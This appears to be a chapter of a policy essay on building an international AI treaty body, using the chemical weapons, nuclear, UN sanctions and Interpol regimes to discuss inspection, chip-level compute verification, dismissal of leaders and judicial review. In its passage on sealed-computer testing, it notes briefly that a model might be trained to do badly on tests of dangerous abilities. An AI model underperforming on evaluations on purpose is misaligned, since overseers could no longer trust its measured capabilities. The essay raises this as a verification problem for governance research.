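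How strong a vote a country should have also depends on the decision. Countries without developers have a good claim to an equal voice on containment and the reporting of escapes, since a failure can harm them directly. Their claim is weaker when the council decides which of two American companies should get a licence first. The treaty could therefore require both majorities for safety limits and let the secretariat decide the order of licence applications under published rules. This would also leave fewer votes that a great power would want to buy.

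## Limiting what inspectors and enforcers can do

Even if the council votes fairly, the people who carry out its decisions can abuse their powers. Enforcing the rules takes four powers: collecting information, inspecting sites, judging whether the facts amount to a breach, and punishing it. The two best-known inspection regimes divide these powers among several offices.

| Power | Chemical weapons | Nuclear material |
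|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | National authorities declare their chemical plants to the secretariat | States declare their material, and some governments pass on intelligence |
| Inspecting | OPCW secretariat | IAEA secretariat |
| Judging a breach | Mainly the Executive Council | Board of governors |
| Punishing it | The conference can suspend a member's rights or recommend joint measures; only the UN Security Council can authorise force | Mainly the UN Security Council |

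Finding facts and judging them require different skills (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A chemist can show that a sample contains the nerve agent sarin. But if a citizen of a member state uses a chemical weapon while fighting in an insurgency abroad, someone has to judge whether the state broke the treaty, failed to enforce its own law or couldn't reach him.

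Dividing the powers also protects the inspected state. An inspector who could impose fines would have a reason to find breaches, and staff at the site would treat every routine question as the start of a prosecution. With separate offices, a state is penalized only if inspectors report a breach and a council accepts the report, so bias in one office is not enough. The drawback is that any one office can stall the whole process.

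The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is vague about who makes the final judgement on whether a state has complied. Some negotiators wanted each state to judge the others' compliance, while others wanted the Executive Council to do it. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the council can make this judgement. An AI treaty should state who decides, because a state facing punishment will first question the authority of whoever ruled against it.

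### How the United States used the UN's inspectors

After the Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had the job of finding and destroying Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had few technical resources of its own, so it borrowed experts and equipment from governments. The United States used this arrangement for two eavesdropping operations.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about one American eavesdropping operation in Iraq. The United States supplied equipment to intercept the radio messages of the security services that were hiding Iraq's weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that American officials gave UNSCOM the intercepted material that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. The officials argued that they could hardly avoid learning other things, because the same services also guarded Saddam Hussein's regime.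 Newspapers reported that the material helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

The other operation was secret even from UNSCOM, as Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post. UNSCOM monitored Iraqi weapons sites with cameras, and its staff had to drive out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in them that intercepted ordinary Iraqi military communications. An UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in an army corps's troop rotations.

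Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the White House admitted gathering intelligence but would not comment on whether it had deceived UNSCOM. Rolf Ekeus, who chaired UNSCOM when the relays went up, doubted the story. He said Iraqi technicians took the stations apart all the time and would have noticed anything that did not belong.

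If Gellman's sources are right, American officials knew that they might discredit international arms control and went ahead because they thought discovery unlikely. A treaty clause against spying would not have changed their decision, but a higher chance of discovery might have. In 1999, a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM employ its own inspectors wherever possible instead of borrowing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The UN adopted this recommendation when it replaced UNSCOM at the end of that year.

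An AI inspectorate should be just as careful about borrowed equipment. A monitoring device in a data centre could have a hidden function, as the relays allegedly did, so several rival states should be able to examine its design. The host should also be able to take apart a few devices chosen at random.

### Iran's quarrel with the IAEA

Iran's main complaint against the IAEA is about what other countries did after one of the agency's findings. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Iranian officials blamed the agency for providing a justification for the attacks, according to TRT World's *IAEA*. In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law. Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran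 slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

Iran has also accused the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, of passing sensitive information about its sites to the United States and Israel. Savage Minds' newsletter article *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports this accusation but gives no evidence for it. In November 2026 an Iranian deputy foreign minister suggested, without offering proof, that the agency probably wanted to return to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). But anyone who inspects a bombed enrichment plant will learn how badly it was damaged, whatever the reason for the visit.

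A second war began in February 2026. In June, Iran and the United States agreed in principle to end it, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections have not resumed at the bombed sites. In the latest quarter, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The agency doesn't know what happened to 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

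In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called this "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would probably block further pressure there, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief replied that the agency cannot demand access to sites under threat while it refuses to condemn attacks on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

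Iran has had a real reason to hide where its uranium is since its nuclear sites came under attack again in 2026. But a government that wanted the uranium for a bomb would give the same reason, and inspectors cannot tell which motive Iran has without access. Dividing the four powers did not protect Iran, because Israel and the United States acted outside the regime.

An AI treaty could bar members from attacking each other's declared data centres and require the director-general to condemn any such attack. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement about their nuclear installations in 1988, and they exchange lists of those installations every January. A ban would not stop a determined great power from attacking, but it would remove one excuse for closing sites to inspectors.

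### Managed access and the inspection nobody has requested

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have to enter places with unrelated secrets, such as military bases and drug companies' laboratories. The treaty therefore provides for managed access, in which the host shields those secrets while showing inspectors what they need to see. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit a chemical test to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to pick a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve any suspicion of a violation in another way.

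These rules matter most in a challenge inspection, which can cover any site and which the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31 states, vote against it within 12 hours. Afterwards the council considers whether the request was an abuse and whether the accuser should pay for the inspection.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the OPCW has rehearsed them, including in the United States in 2001. After a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder onto a residential building in Douma, Syria, in April 2018, killing about 43 people, governments relied on a fact-finding mission that the OPCW had created outside the challenge procedure. Greengarden (2020) called a challenge inspection request "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection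 Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

A state that requests an inspection is publicly accusing another state, and it looks careless or dishonest if inspectors find nothing. Inspectors may find nothing even when the accusation is true, because they may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they can enter the site. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and the accused state can ask for an inspection in return. Members have gentler options as well. Trapp describes how the OPCW treated many early failures as "implementation deficiencies" and offered help, partly to avoid political hostility. The unused procedure may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

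Inspections that imply no accusation have a better record than challenge inspections. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces without giving a reason. They made more than 300 in total before the pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020. An AI body could give each member a similar quota and choose further sites at random. If inspectors visited a random 10% of declared data centres each month, they would have a 34% chance of visiting a given site during a four-month forbidden training run (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Visiting 30% a month would raise the chance to 76%. Challenge inspections would then be needed mainly for undeclared sites.

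### What an AI inspector would learn

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips. Verification could leak sensitive information, as Scher and colleagues admit, and the danger depends on what inspectors handle.

| What inspectors examine | What else they could learn | How someone could exploit it | A narrower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and chips | Computing capacity, suppliers, weak points in the power supply | Planning sabotage, or forecasting a rival's next model | Seals, cameras and a count of the chips |
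| Records of computer use | Size and timing of training runs | Trading shares before a release | A signed statement that the total is below the limit |
| Training code | Methods that took years to develop | Copying them for a company at home | Reading it in the host's secure room and taking nothing away |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | The complete model | Running a stolen copy | Testing the model inside a sealed computer |
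| Tests of an unreleased model | Its abilities and the gaps in its safeguards | Misusing it, or warning a rival | Releasing only the result |

Most of the narrower checks are a digital form of managed access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how chips could confirm the size of a training run without exposing the model. Each chip counts the calculations it contributes and attaches a signed receipt to its results. Other chips add up these receipts and produce a single statement, such as "this model used less than 10²⁴ FLOP". Inspectors see the statement but not the exact total, the code or the weights.

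Proving that a developer has not trained a forbidden model is harder, because the receipts must account for everything the chips did. In one month, 10,000 H100s running at full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI ban begins, would take them only 28 hours, or 4% of the month. The receipts must therefore cover almost all of the chips' time, including proof of when they were idle.

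A sealed computer can also test a model while keeping the weights secret from the tester and the questions secret from the developer. Researchers have built a prototype with existing hardware. But a developer might have trained the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem. A chip also cannot detect intentions, because the calculations that find a flaw in a computer system look the same whether someone plans to repair it or exploit it.

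If a claim is too vague for a chip to check, such as the claim that a model is "safe", an inspector may have to read the detailed records in a controlled room. The inspector can still remember a good idea and later take a job with a competitor. The treaty could bar inspectors from working for any developer for some years afterwards, though the body would have to pay them enough to accept this.

### Chip rules that several states must sign

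Petrie and colleagues call their design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can observe the data going in and out. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign statements, so nobody can use a compromised chip to sign false ones. One version of the device only confirms facts, while another also enforces rules, for example by blocking a large training run that has no licence. A software update can change the rules, but the device accepts an update only if enough of the chosen authorities have signed it.

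Suppose five states each hold a signing key, and an update needs three signatures. No government can then raise the limit for its own companies or lower it for a rival's without help from two others. A thief would also need three keys. If each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least three is about 0.12%. If all five states store their keys in the same faulty product, that chance could be close to 5%.

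Requiring several major states to sign every rule does not prevent those states from acting together. Petrie and colleagues expect the requirement to keep the rules to matters of genuine international security, which is plausible when the signers are rivals with opposing interests. But the United States and China might both want to keep newcomers out of advanced AI, and a rule that did so would have valid signatures.

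Signatures also control only who changes the rules, not what the new rules contain. David Dalrymple, who invented flexHEGs, wanted permanent limits on updates so that none could make a chip report on its owner. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now think this is probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define a term like "backdoor" with mathematical precision and write error-free software to enforce the definition. States with the power to write the rules also might not agree to such limits.

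States can also do harm by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless their owners install an update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. If *k* of *n* states must sign each update, any *n* − *k* + 1 states can block it. If three of five must sign, any three could switch off every chip by withholding their signatures. Requiring four signatures would make an abusive rule harder to pass, but it would let any two states cause a shutdown. A safer design would let chips that miss an update fall back on simple rules that still allow small clusters and approved work.

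Requiring more signatures does not protect against a flaw that someone inserts at the factory, so Petrie and colleagues want published designs and international supervision of production. The system also does not control older chips that lack the device, and a country with its own chip factories could leave the system by making ordinary chips again.

In 2025 flexHEGs were still only "conceptual", according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they think strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years to develop. Some components exist, such as chips that keep data encrypted while processing it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding devices to existing hardware or changing only its software. Early versions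 might rely on locks, seals and cameras, so inspectors would still have to visit occasionally and would need a register of the chips' owners and locations. An AI body founded in the next few years should therefore not depend on flexHEGs.

### Who should enforce the rules

Chips that enforce rules are an extreme form of central enforcement. They would apply the same limit to an American company as to a Kenyan one, and could stop a forbidden run before it finished. But they would enforce a mistaken or abusive rule just as quickly in every country. Petrie and colleagues point out that devices that only verify facts would give states no new power to coerce. That makes them much safer, although a state could still use what it learned to choose a target for sanctions or bombs.

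Enforcement by member states spreads power more widely but is slow and uneven. The CWC took effect in 1997, and almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999. In 2013, 97 states had yet to adopt all the necessary measures. Trapp argues that patient help creates lasting commitment, and he is probably right where laws and paperwork are missing. But a dangerous training run may be over before such help has any effect.

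States are also reluctant to punish one another, and the penalties an organisation can impose on its own are weak. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights over its chemical weapons, a minor penalty for a government in the middle of a civil war.

Quick detection may therefore do more than harsh punishment to keep states in an agreement. Petrie and colleagues report a simple model in which a state does better to stay if it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race after breaking the agreement, sees at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and values victory at not much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives nearly the same boundary. If the balance of power is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01. If faster detection cuts the chance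 of winning to 50%, breaking the agreement is worth only 0.68. For a government that sees no danger of catastrophe, it is worth 1.13 at the original 75%, so that government will probably leave.

Founders could combine the two kinds of enforcement. The host state would have a few days to act on a breach found by the council. If the state did nothing, the other members would stop selling it chips. In an emergency, the director-general could order a single training run to pause for 14 days, but only the council could extend the pause. Inspectors would report the facts and have no vote on either decision. The developer could appeal, and if the order turned out to be wrong, the developer would have lost two weeks of training.

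## Reviewing decisions and removing leaders

A developer that loses two weeks of training to a mistaken pause order cannot easily sue the body that issued it. The treaties that create international organisations usually make them immune from national courts, so that the host country can't use its own judges to control them. But immunity can leave injured people with no court to hear their claims. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but nobody ever set one up. When victims sued in New York, the courts dismissed the case because the UN was immune.

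The founders of an AI body therefore have to write review into its treaty. Review also protects the body. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held that whether a court should respect an organisation's immunity depends partly on whether the injured person has another reasonable way to be heard. McHenry and Kamara (2025), who lead the commission that reviews the files of the police organisation Interpol, told its members in *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* that an effective remedy safeguards Interpol's immunity.

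### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became director-general of the OPCW in 1997. In May 2000 its members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year before his first term ended. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, and later accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said the Americans really wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war.

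In March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained, so it fell well short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then obtained a special session of the full conference, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The conference gave only one reason in its decision, a "lack of confidence" in him.

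Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW replied that the tribunal had no authority to hear the case, because a director-general was not a staff member and his dismissal was a political decision. The judges rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* in July 2003. They reasoned that the director-general was the organisation's most senior official, and that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the motives are political. The staff rules required an internal appeal first, but the judges let Bustani skip it because a board he had once supervised would have had to advise his successor.

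The judges found Bustani's dismissal unlawful and set it aside. They wrote that if states could dismiss the head of an organisation at will, its officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal in exceptional cases, but the accused must first be able to defend himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani received his salary up to May 2005, when his term would have ended, and €50,000 for moral injury. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor had already been in office for about a year. The United States therefore got the result it wanted, and the OPCW paid the damages from a budget that all its members share.

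*The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* notes that the head of an organisation is both an employee and an office-holder. A tribunal can compensate an employee with money, but it is harder to argue that judges should make states work with an office-holder they distrust. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* stresses that the ruling strengthened the autonomy of international organisations. The ruling did so in principle, but an AI inspectorate would need protection before a dismissal took effect, because an interim head could cancel inspections long before a tribunal ruled.

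### Protecting an honest head and removing a bad one

The OPCW's director-general serves for four years and can be reappointed once. A head who hopes for a second term has a reason not to offend the states that will decide on it. A single term of six or seven years would remove that reason, though the members would have to live longer with a poor choice.

The treaty should also list grounds for dismissal that investigators can find evidence of: corruption, passing secrets to a government, ignoring a tribunal's ruling and lasting incapacity. "Lack of confidence" is too vague, since a state may lose confidence in an inspector who finds what it was hiding. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, allows the prosecutor to be removed only for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or inability to do the job. A majority of all its states parties must then vote for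 removal in a secret ballot.

The outcome of a removal vote can depend on whether the rule counts all members or only the votes cast. The table applies three possible majorities to the vote on Bustani and to two invented votes on a head whom an independent panel has found corrupt. The tribunal accounts for 100 states in the Bustani vote.

| Vote among 100 states | Two-thirds of votes cast | Majority of all members | Two-thirds of all members |
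|---|---|---|---|
| Bustani: 48 for, 7 against, 45 abstaining or absent | Removed (87%) | Stays | Stays |
| Corrupt head with few allies: 80 for, 10 against, 10 abstaining | Removed (89%) | Removed | Removed |
| Corrupt head with a loyal bloc: 60 for, 35 against, 5 abstaining | Stays (63%) | Removed | Stays |

Requiring a majority of all members gives the right result in all three cases. But that rule alone would not be enough protection, because 51 states could still dismiss an honest head. The independent panel should therefore have to find that one of the listed grounds applies before the members may vote.

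The procedure could start with a written accusation from a tenth of the members. Three judges from outside the body would hear both sides and report within 60 days. During that time, the council could suspend the head on full pay by a two-thirds vote, and a deputy from another country would take over. The suspension should end automatically after 60 days, and the council should not be able to impose a second one for the same accusation, because open-ended or repeated suspensions would let it remove the head without proving anything.

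Investigations do sometimes lead to the removal of powerful officials. In 2023 WHO dismissed Takeshi Kasai, its regional director for the Western Pacific, after an investigation into staff complaints of racist and abusive behaviour found misconduct. He had been on leave since August 2022, so he was not running the office while the case continued.

A head may also be honest but incompetent. The treaty could allow dismissal without a finding of fault if three-quarters of all members agreed and the body paid the head's salary to the end of the term. One government would struggle to assemble that majority, but it could win votes by threatening the body's funding. Bustani told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. A state that stopped paying during a dismissal case could lose its vote in that case, and the other members would fear the threat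 less because the body would have a reserve.

The leader's contract should name the tribunal that will hear any dispute, as UNESCO decided to do for its director-general in 1999. It should also let that tribunal suspend a dismissal within days if the members have skipped a required step. Compensation three years later is a poor remedy if the members dismissed the leader to stop an inspection.

### Yassin Kadi and the UN sanctions list

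Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was punished without a hearing. On 19 October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban, according to Statewatch (2008). Every UN member state then had to freeze his assets. Kadi could not see the evidence or put his case to an independent reviewer. Because the committee, which had the same 15 members as the Security Council, decided by consensus, any member could block his removal from the list.

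The EU carried out the freeze through its own regulation, which Kadi could challenge in the EU's courts. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice (2008) ruled that these courts could review EU measures implementing Security Council resolutions, and that this regulation infringed his fundamental rights. Because the EU had not told Kadi why it was freezing his money, he could not defend himself and the courts could not review the EU's reasons. The court did not rule on the UN listing, which remained in force. But the decision meant that European governments might be unable to carry out UN sanctions unless the people on the list had better legal protection.

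The judges left Kadi's money frozen and gave the Council of the EU three months to provide its reasons, as Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008) reported. If the suspicions were true, releasing the money immediately would have let him move it before the EU could correct its procedure. The EU gave him a short summary of its reasons and kept the freeze, so he went back to court.

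In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the person concerned and reports to the committee. At first, the committee could ignore the report. In June 2011 the Council changed the rule so that the Ombudsperson's advice to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the listing or a member refers the case to the Council.

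Suppose each of the 15 members independently accepts a good recommendation to remove someone from the list with probability 0.9. If all 15 have to agree, the recommendation succeeds only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). Under the 2011 rule, the committee can stop it only if all 15 reject it, which would practically never happen. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson had reviewed his case and he had spent eleven years on the list.

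The system still has weaknesses. A committee member that fails to persuade the others can take the case to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. The Ombudsperson sees classified evidence only if the government that holds it agrees. People on most other UN sanctions lists cannot use the office. In 2021 the Ombudsperson, Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned over the office's lack of institutional independence.

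An AI body could adapt the 2011 rule to its orders against developers. If an independent reviewer recommended lifting an order, it would end unless four-fifths of the council voted to keep it. Requiring a unanimous vote would be too risky, because if the reviewer made a mistake, a single ally of the developer on the council could end the order on a dangerous project. That would be harder to correct than wrongly unfreezing a bank account, which can be frozen again with perhaps some of the money lost, because nobody can reliably recover a model once copies have spread.

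### Interpol's notices and its review commission

Interpol passes police requests between its 196 member countries. A country uses a red notice to ask police everywhere to find someone and provisionally arrest them for extradition. It can also send a similar request, called a diffusion, directly to selected countries. A government that wants to silence a critic abroad can accuse them of an ordinary crime, such as fraud, and request a red notice.

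Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids it from taking part in political activities. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026), a task force in the secretariat reviews every red notice before publication. Anyone can then ask the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF) to delete data about them, and the CCF's decisions bind Interpol. Interpol's General Assembly elects the CCF's seven members to five-year terms, which it can renew once for three years.

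The latest full figures are for 2024, when the commission received a record 2,586 admissible requests and completed 2,717. Of the new requests, 37% asked whether Interpol held data on someone, 45% asked for deletion or correction, and 18% asked the commission to revise an earlier decision, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *Lyon, France* (2026). In about 60% of the deletion cases it decided, the commission found that the data broke Interpol's rules. The share that complied rose from 26% in 2022 to 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2024, according to Bromund's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF*.

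The 60% figure does not mean that most notices are abusive, because people with a good case are more likely to complain and the figure includes cases in which the national police never answered the commission's questions. McHenry and Kamara report that in the more difficult cases, which the members decide at their sessions, 65% of the data complied. The commission can decide only whether the data meet Interpol's rules, not whether an accusation is true or whether a country's courts are fair in general.

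But many bad requests get through the first check. Red Notice Monitor reports that in 2024 Interpol issued 15,548 red notices, and its task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions. The commission still removed at least 322 notices that year, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*.

Outsiders rarely see which governments cause the most trouble, but a whistleblower passed thousands of documents to the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose, which published their findings in January 2026. Over 11 years, about 700 people wanted by Russia complained to the commission, and about 400 got their notices or diffusions cancelled, according to Meduza's *Россия годами использует механизмы Интерпола, чтобы преследовать своих критиков за рубежом* (2026). Both figures are higher than for any other country. Interpol introduced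 extra checks on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, yet 90% of Russian requests passed the first screening in 2024, according to Holod's *Россию обвинили в использовании Интерпола для преследования критиков Кремля* (2026). Interpol replied that some of the accusations probably came from misunderstanding how its systems work.

Governments can avoid review by the commission by using Interpol's network to send messages directly between national police offices. According to Holod, Moscow told police in Abu Dhabi that Interpol had refused a red notice, but still asked for help in finding the suspect. In 2024 and 2025 Interpol's members voted to restrict oversight of such messages. According to INTERPOL's *About the CCF*, the commission can now review them only if someone reports a serious violation. EJIL: Talk! objects that the person concerned will usually never know about the message. Both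 writers work for a firm that represents people challenging notices, so they have an interest in wider review, but the objection is sound. An AI body would have the same problem if its inspectors could exchange information with their home governments through a channel that reviewers were not allowed to see.

### What the four reviewers can do

| | ILO tribunal | European Court of Justice | UN Ombudsperson | Interpol's commission |
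|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Officials of participating organisations | People directly affected by EU measures | People and groups on the Islamic State and al-Qaeda list | Anyone seeking access to, or deletion of, data about them |
| Access to secret evidence | Can request documents, subject to confidentiality rules | Can request evidence from EU authorities, but cannot force the UN to supply it | Only what governments agree to share | All data in Interpol's system, but direct police messages only after a reported violation |
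| Binding force | Can annul a decision and award money | Can annul EU measures, but not UN ones | Advice to remove takes effect unless the committee or Security Council prevents it | Can order Interpol to delete data |
| Speed | One year in Bustani's case | Nearly seven years for Kadi's first judgment | Roughly six to ten months to report, then time for the committee | Nine-month limit for deletion requests, which can be extended |
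| Who appoints | The International Labour Conference | EU governments, by agreement | The UN Secretary-General, after consulting the committee | Interpol's General Assembly |

The European Court of Justice has strong legal powers and judges whom the Security Council does not appoint, but seven years is too long for an AI developer to wait for a ruling. The Ombudsperson is faster and has changed outcomes without formally overruling anyone. Interpol's commission lets almost anyone complain, which matters because a global body can harm people who have no government willing to defend them. An AI body's tribunal should hear complaints from individuals and companies as well as states, and be able to suspend an order within days.

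It should also be able to start an investigation without a complaint, since people cannot complain about something they don't know about. Interpol's commission already does some checking of this kind, but it made only three spot checks in 2024, which is very few given that Interpol handles tens of thousands of notices and diffusions a year.

### Secret evidence and published reasons

Secret evidence is hard to challenge because the accused may not know what to deny. In an AI case, a government might claim that an informant saw a forbidden training run but refuse to identify the informant. The tribunal could let a lawyer with security clearance examine the evidence and give the developer a summary it could answer. McHenry and Kamara say Interpol's member countries often ask to withhold information from applicants and do not always explain why. Handling these requests takes a lot of time and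 delays decisions.

The tribunal should ignore any evidence that a government refuses to show even to the judges. The European Court of Justice took this approach in Kadi's second case, in 2013, when it said that courts must decide only on the material they have been given. The body could then lose a case even though the secret accusation was true, but otherwise any government with an intelligence service could punish a competitor by claiming to have proof.

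For every order, the body should publish the rule it applied, the main evidence and its answer to the developer's objections. It could put trade secrets and intelligence in a closed annex for the judges. Requiring publication within seven days would prevent officials from inventing a better explanation months later. The judges in Bustani's case had to rely on American statements to work out what the states had meant by "lack of confidence", and Kadi initially had no reasons to answer. Published reasons would also let outsiders compare cases and notice if the body treated one country's laboratories more harshly than another's.

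### Audits and whistleblowers

Auditors can find abuses that nobody has complained about if they check decisions as well as money. In the example of the forty states, an auditor could compare how long companies from each country wait for a licence. If the bloc's companies get theirs much sooner, the auditor should ask for the files and look for a legitimate explanation. The auditor should report directly to the full assembly, because the council may contain the majority responsible for the delay. National audit offices already audit many UN bodies. An AI body could use offices from two countries outside the largest bloc and replace one every three years.

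Some abuses will be visible only to staff, and even senior people can suffer for reporting them. Fauth (2006), in *Semi-Annual Review of ILO Administrative Tribunal Decisions*, describes a director-level official at the International Telecommunication Union who suffered harassment as a whistleblower. A junior inspector on a one-year contract would be more vulnerable. The treaty should let staff report wrongdoing directly to the tribunal. If the body dismisses or demotes someone within two years of a report, it should have to prove that the report was not the reason.

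Confidentiality makes whistleblowing harder in an inspectorate. After the chemical attack in Douma, two OPCW inspectors disputed parts of the organisation's findings, and internal documents reached the press in 2019. The OPCW said the two men had breached confidentiality and did not have all the evidence. Russia used the dispute to support its claim that the attack was staged. In 2023 a separate OPCW investigation concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack.

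A formal way to disagree might have limited the damage. Inspectors could attach signed objections to a draft report, and a panel with access to all the evidence would have to answer them before publication. Staff who used this procedure would keep their protection, but anyone who published a model's weights or a chip register would lose it. If the panel hid evidence of a crime, staff should be allowed to take it to the tribunal.

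### Acting first and reviewing later

The main objection to this review is that the body may have to stop a dangerous training run before anyone can hold a hearing. The body can partly solve this with an interim measure, a temporary order that takes effect immediately and receives a full review later.

Suppose a hearing takes ten days. Let *p* be the chance that a training run is dangerous, and suppose that a dangerous run has a 5% chance of causing €10 billion of damage during those ten days. Stopping a harmless run costs its developer €2 million a day. In millions of euros, the expected costs are:

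waiting for the hearing = *p* × 0.05 × 10,000 = 500*p*

acting first = (1 − *p*) × 10 × 2 = 20 × (1 − *p*)

Waiting and acting first cost the same on average when *p*, the chance that the run is dangerous, is about 3.8%. If the chance is 20%, waiting costs an average of €100 million and acting first costs €16 million. If it is 1%, waiting costs €5 million and acting first costs €19.8 million. The numbers are invented, but they show why the body should sometimes act on incomplete evidence.

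A director-general could abuse this argument. If the possible damage is €100 billion instead of €10 billion, the break-even chance falls to about 0.4%. Someone who wants to stop a rival's project can justify almost any pause by imagining a large enough disaster. The later review should therefore check the estimates of probability and damage as well as the procedure.

A temporary order also must not be allowed to last indefinitely. Kadi's asset freeze was supposed to be preventive, but it lasted longer than many prison sentences. A deadline for the reviewers is not enough, because they can miss it. Interpol's commission normally has four months to decide requests for access and nine for requests for deletion, but McHenry and Kamara reported significant delays in 2024 and expected worse ones in 2025. Employment cases can take years. In 2026, Third World Network reported on an ILO tribunal ruling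 about two World Trade Organization deputies who had learned in March 2021 that they would lose their jobs.

The order for the 14-day pause proposed earlier could lapse unless the tribunal approved an extension by the last day. Because the developer might delay the case until the order expired, the judges could extend the pause once, for up to 14 days, if the developer had withheld evidence. They could also follow the European Court of Justice's example and keep a faulty order in place for a few days while the body corrected it.

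The body should act before the tribunal reviews its decision only when it can undo most of the harm of a mistake, as when it can return a seized computer or let a training run resume. Deleting the only copy of a model or publishing a trade secret can't be undone, so such measures should need the tribunal's approval in advance. Having to pay compensation for mistaken pauses would encourage the body to be careful, but the treaty should cap the amount so that officials are not afraid to stop a dangerous run.

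### Who reviews the reviewers?

A reviewer with binding powers can also do harm by letting the guilty go. Disclose alleges in *Moldovan affair* that a corruption network got red notices removed for at least 28 alleged criminals. It alleges that Vitalie Pîrlog, a former chair of Interpol's commission and former Moldovan justice minister, was at the centre of the network. *New details in the Interpol investigation*, from the Prosecutor's Office of Moldova, describes how officials falsely certified that fugitives who had never entered Moldova had sought asylum there. Interpol commonly suspends red notices against asylum seekers, so a false certificate could get a fugitive's notice suspended.

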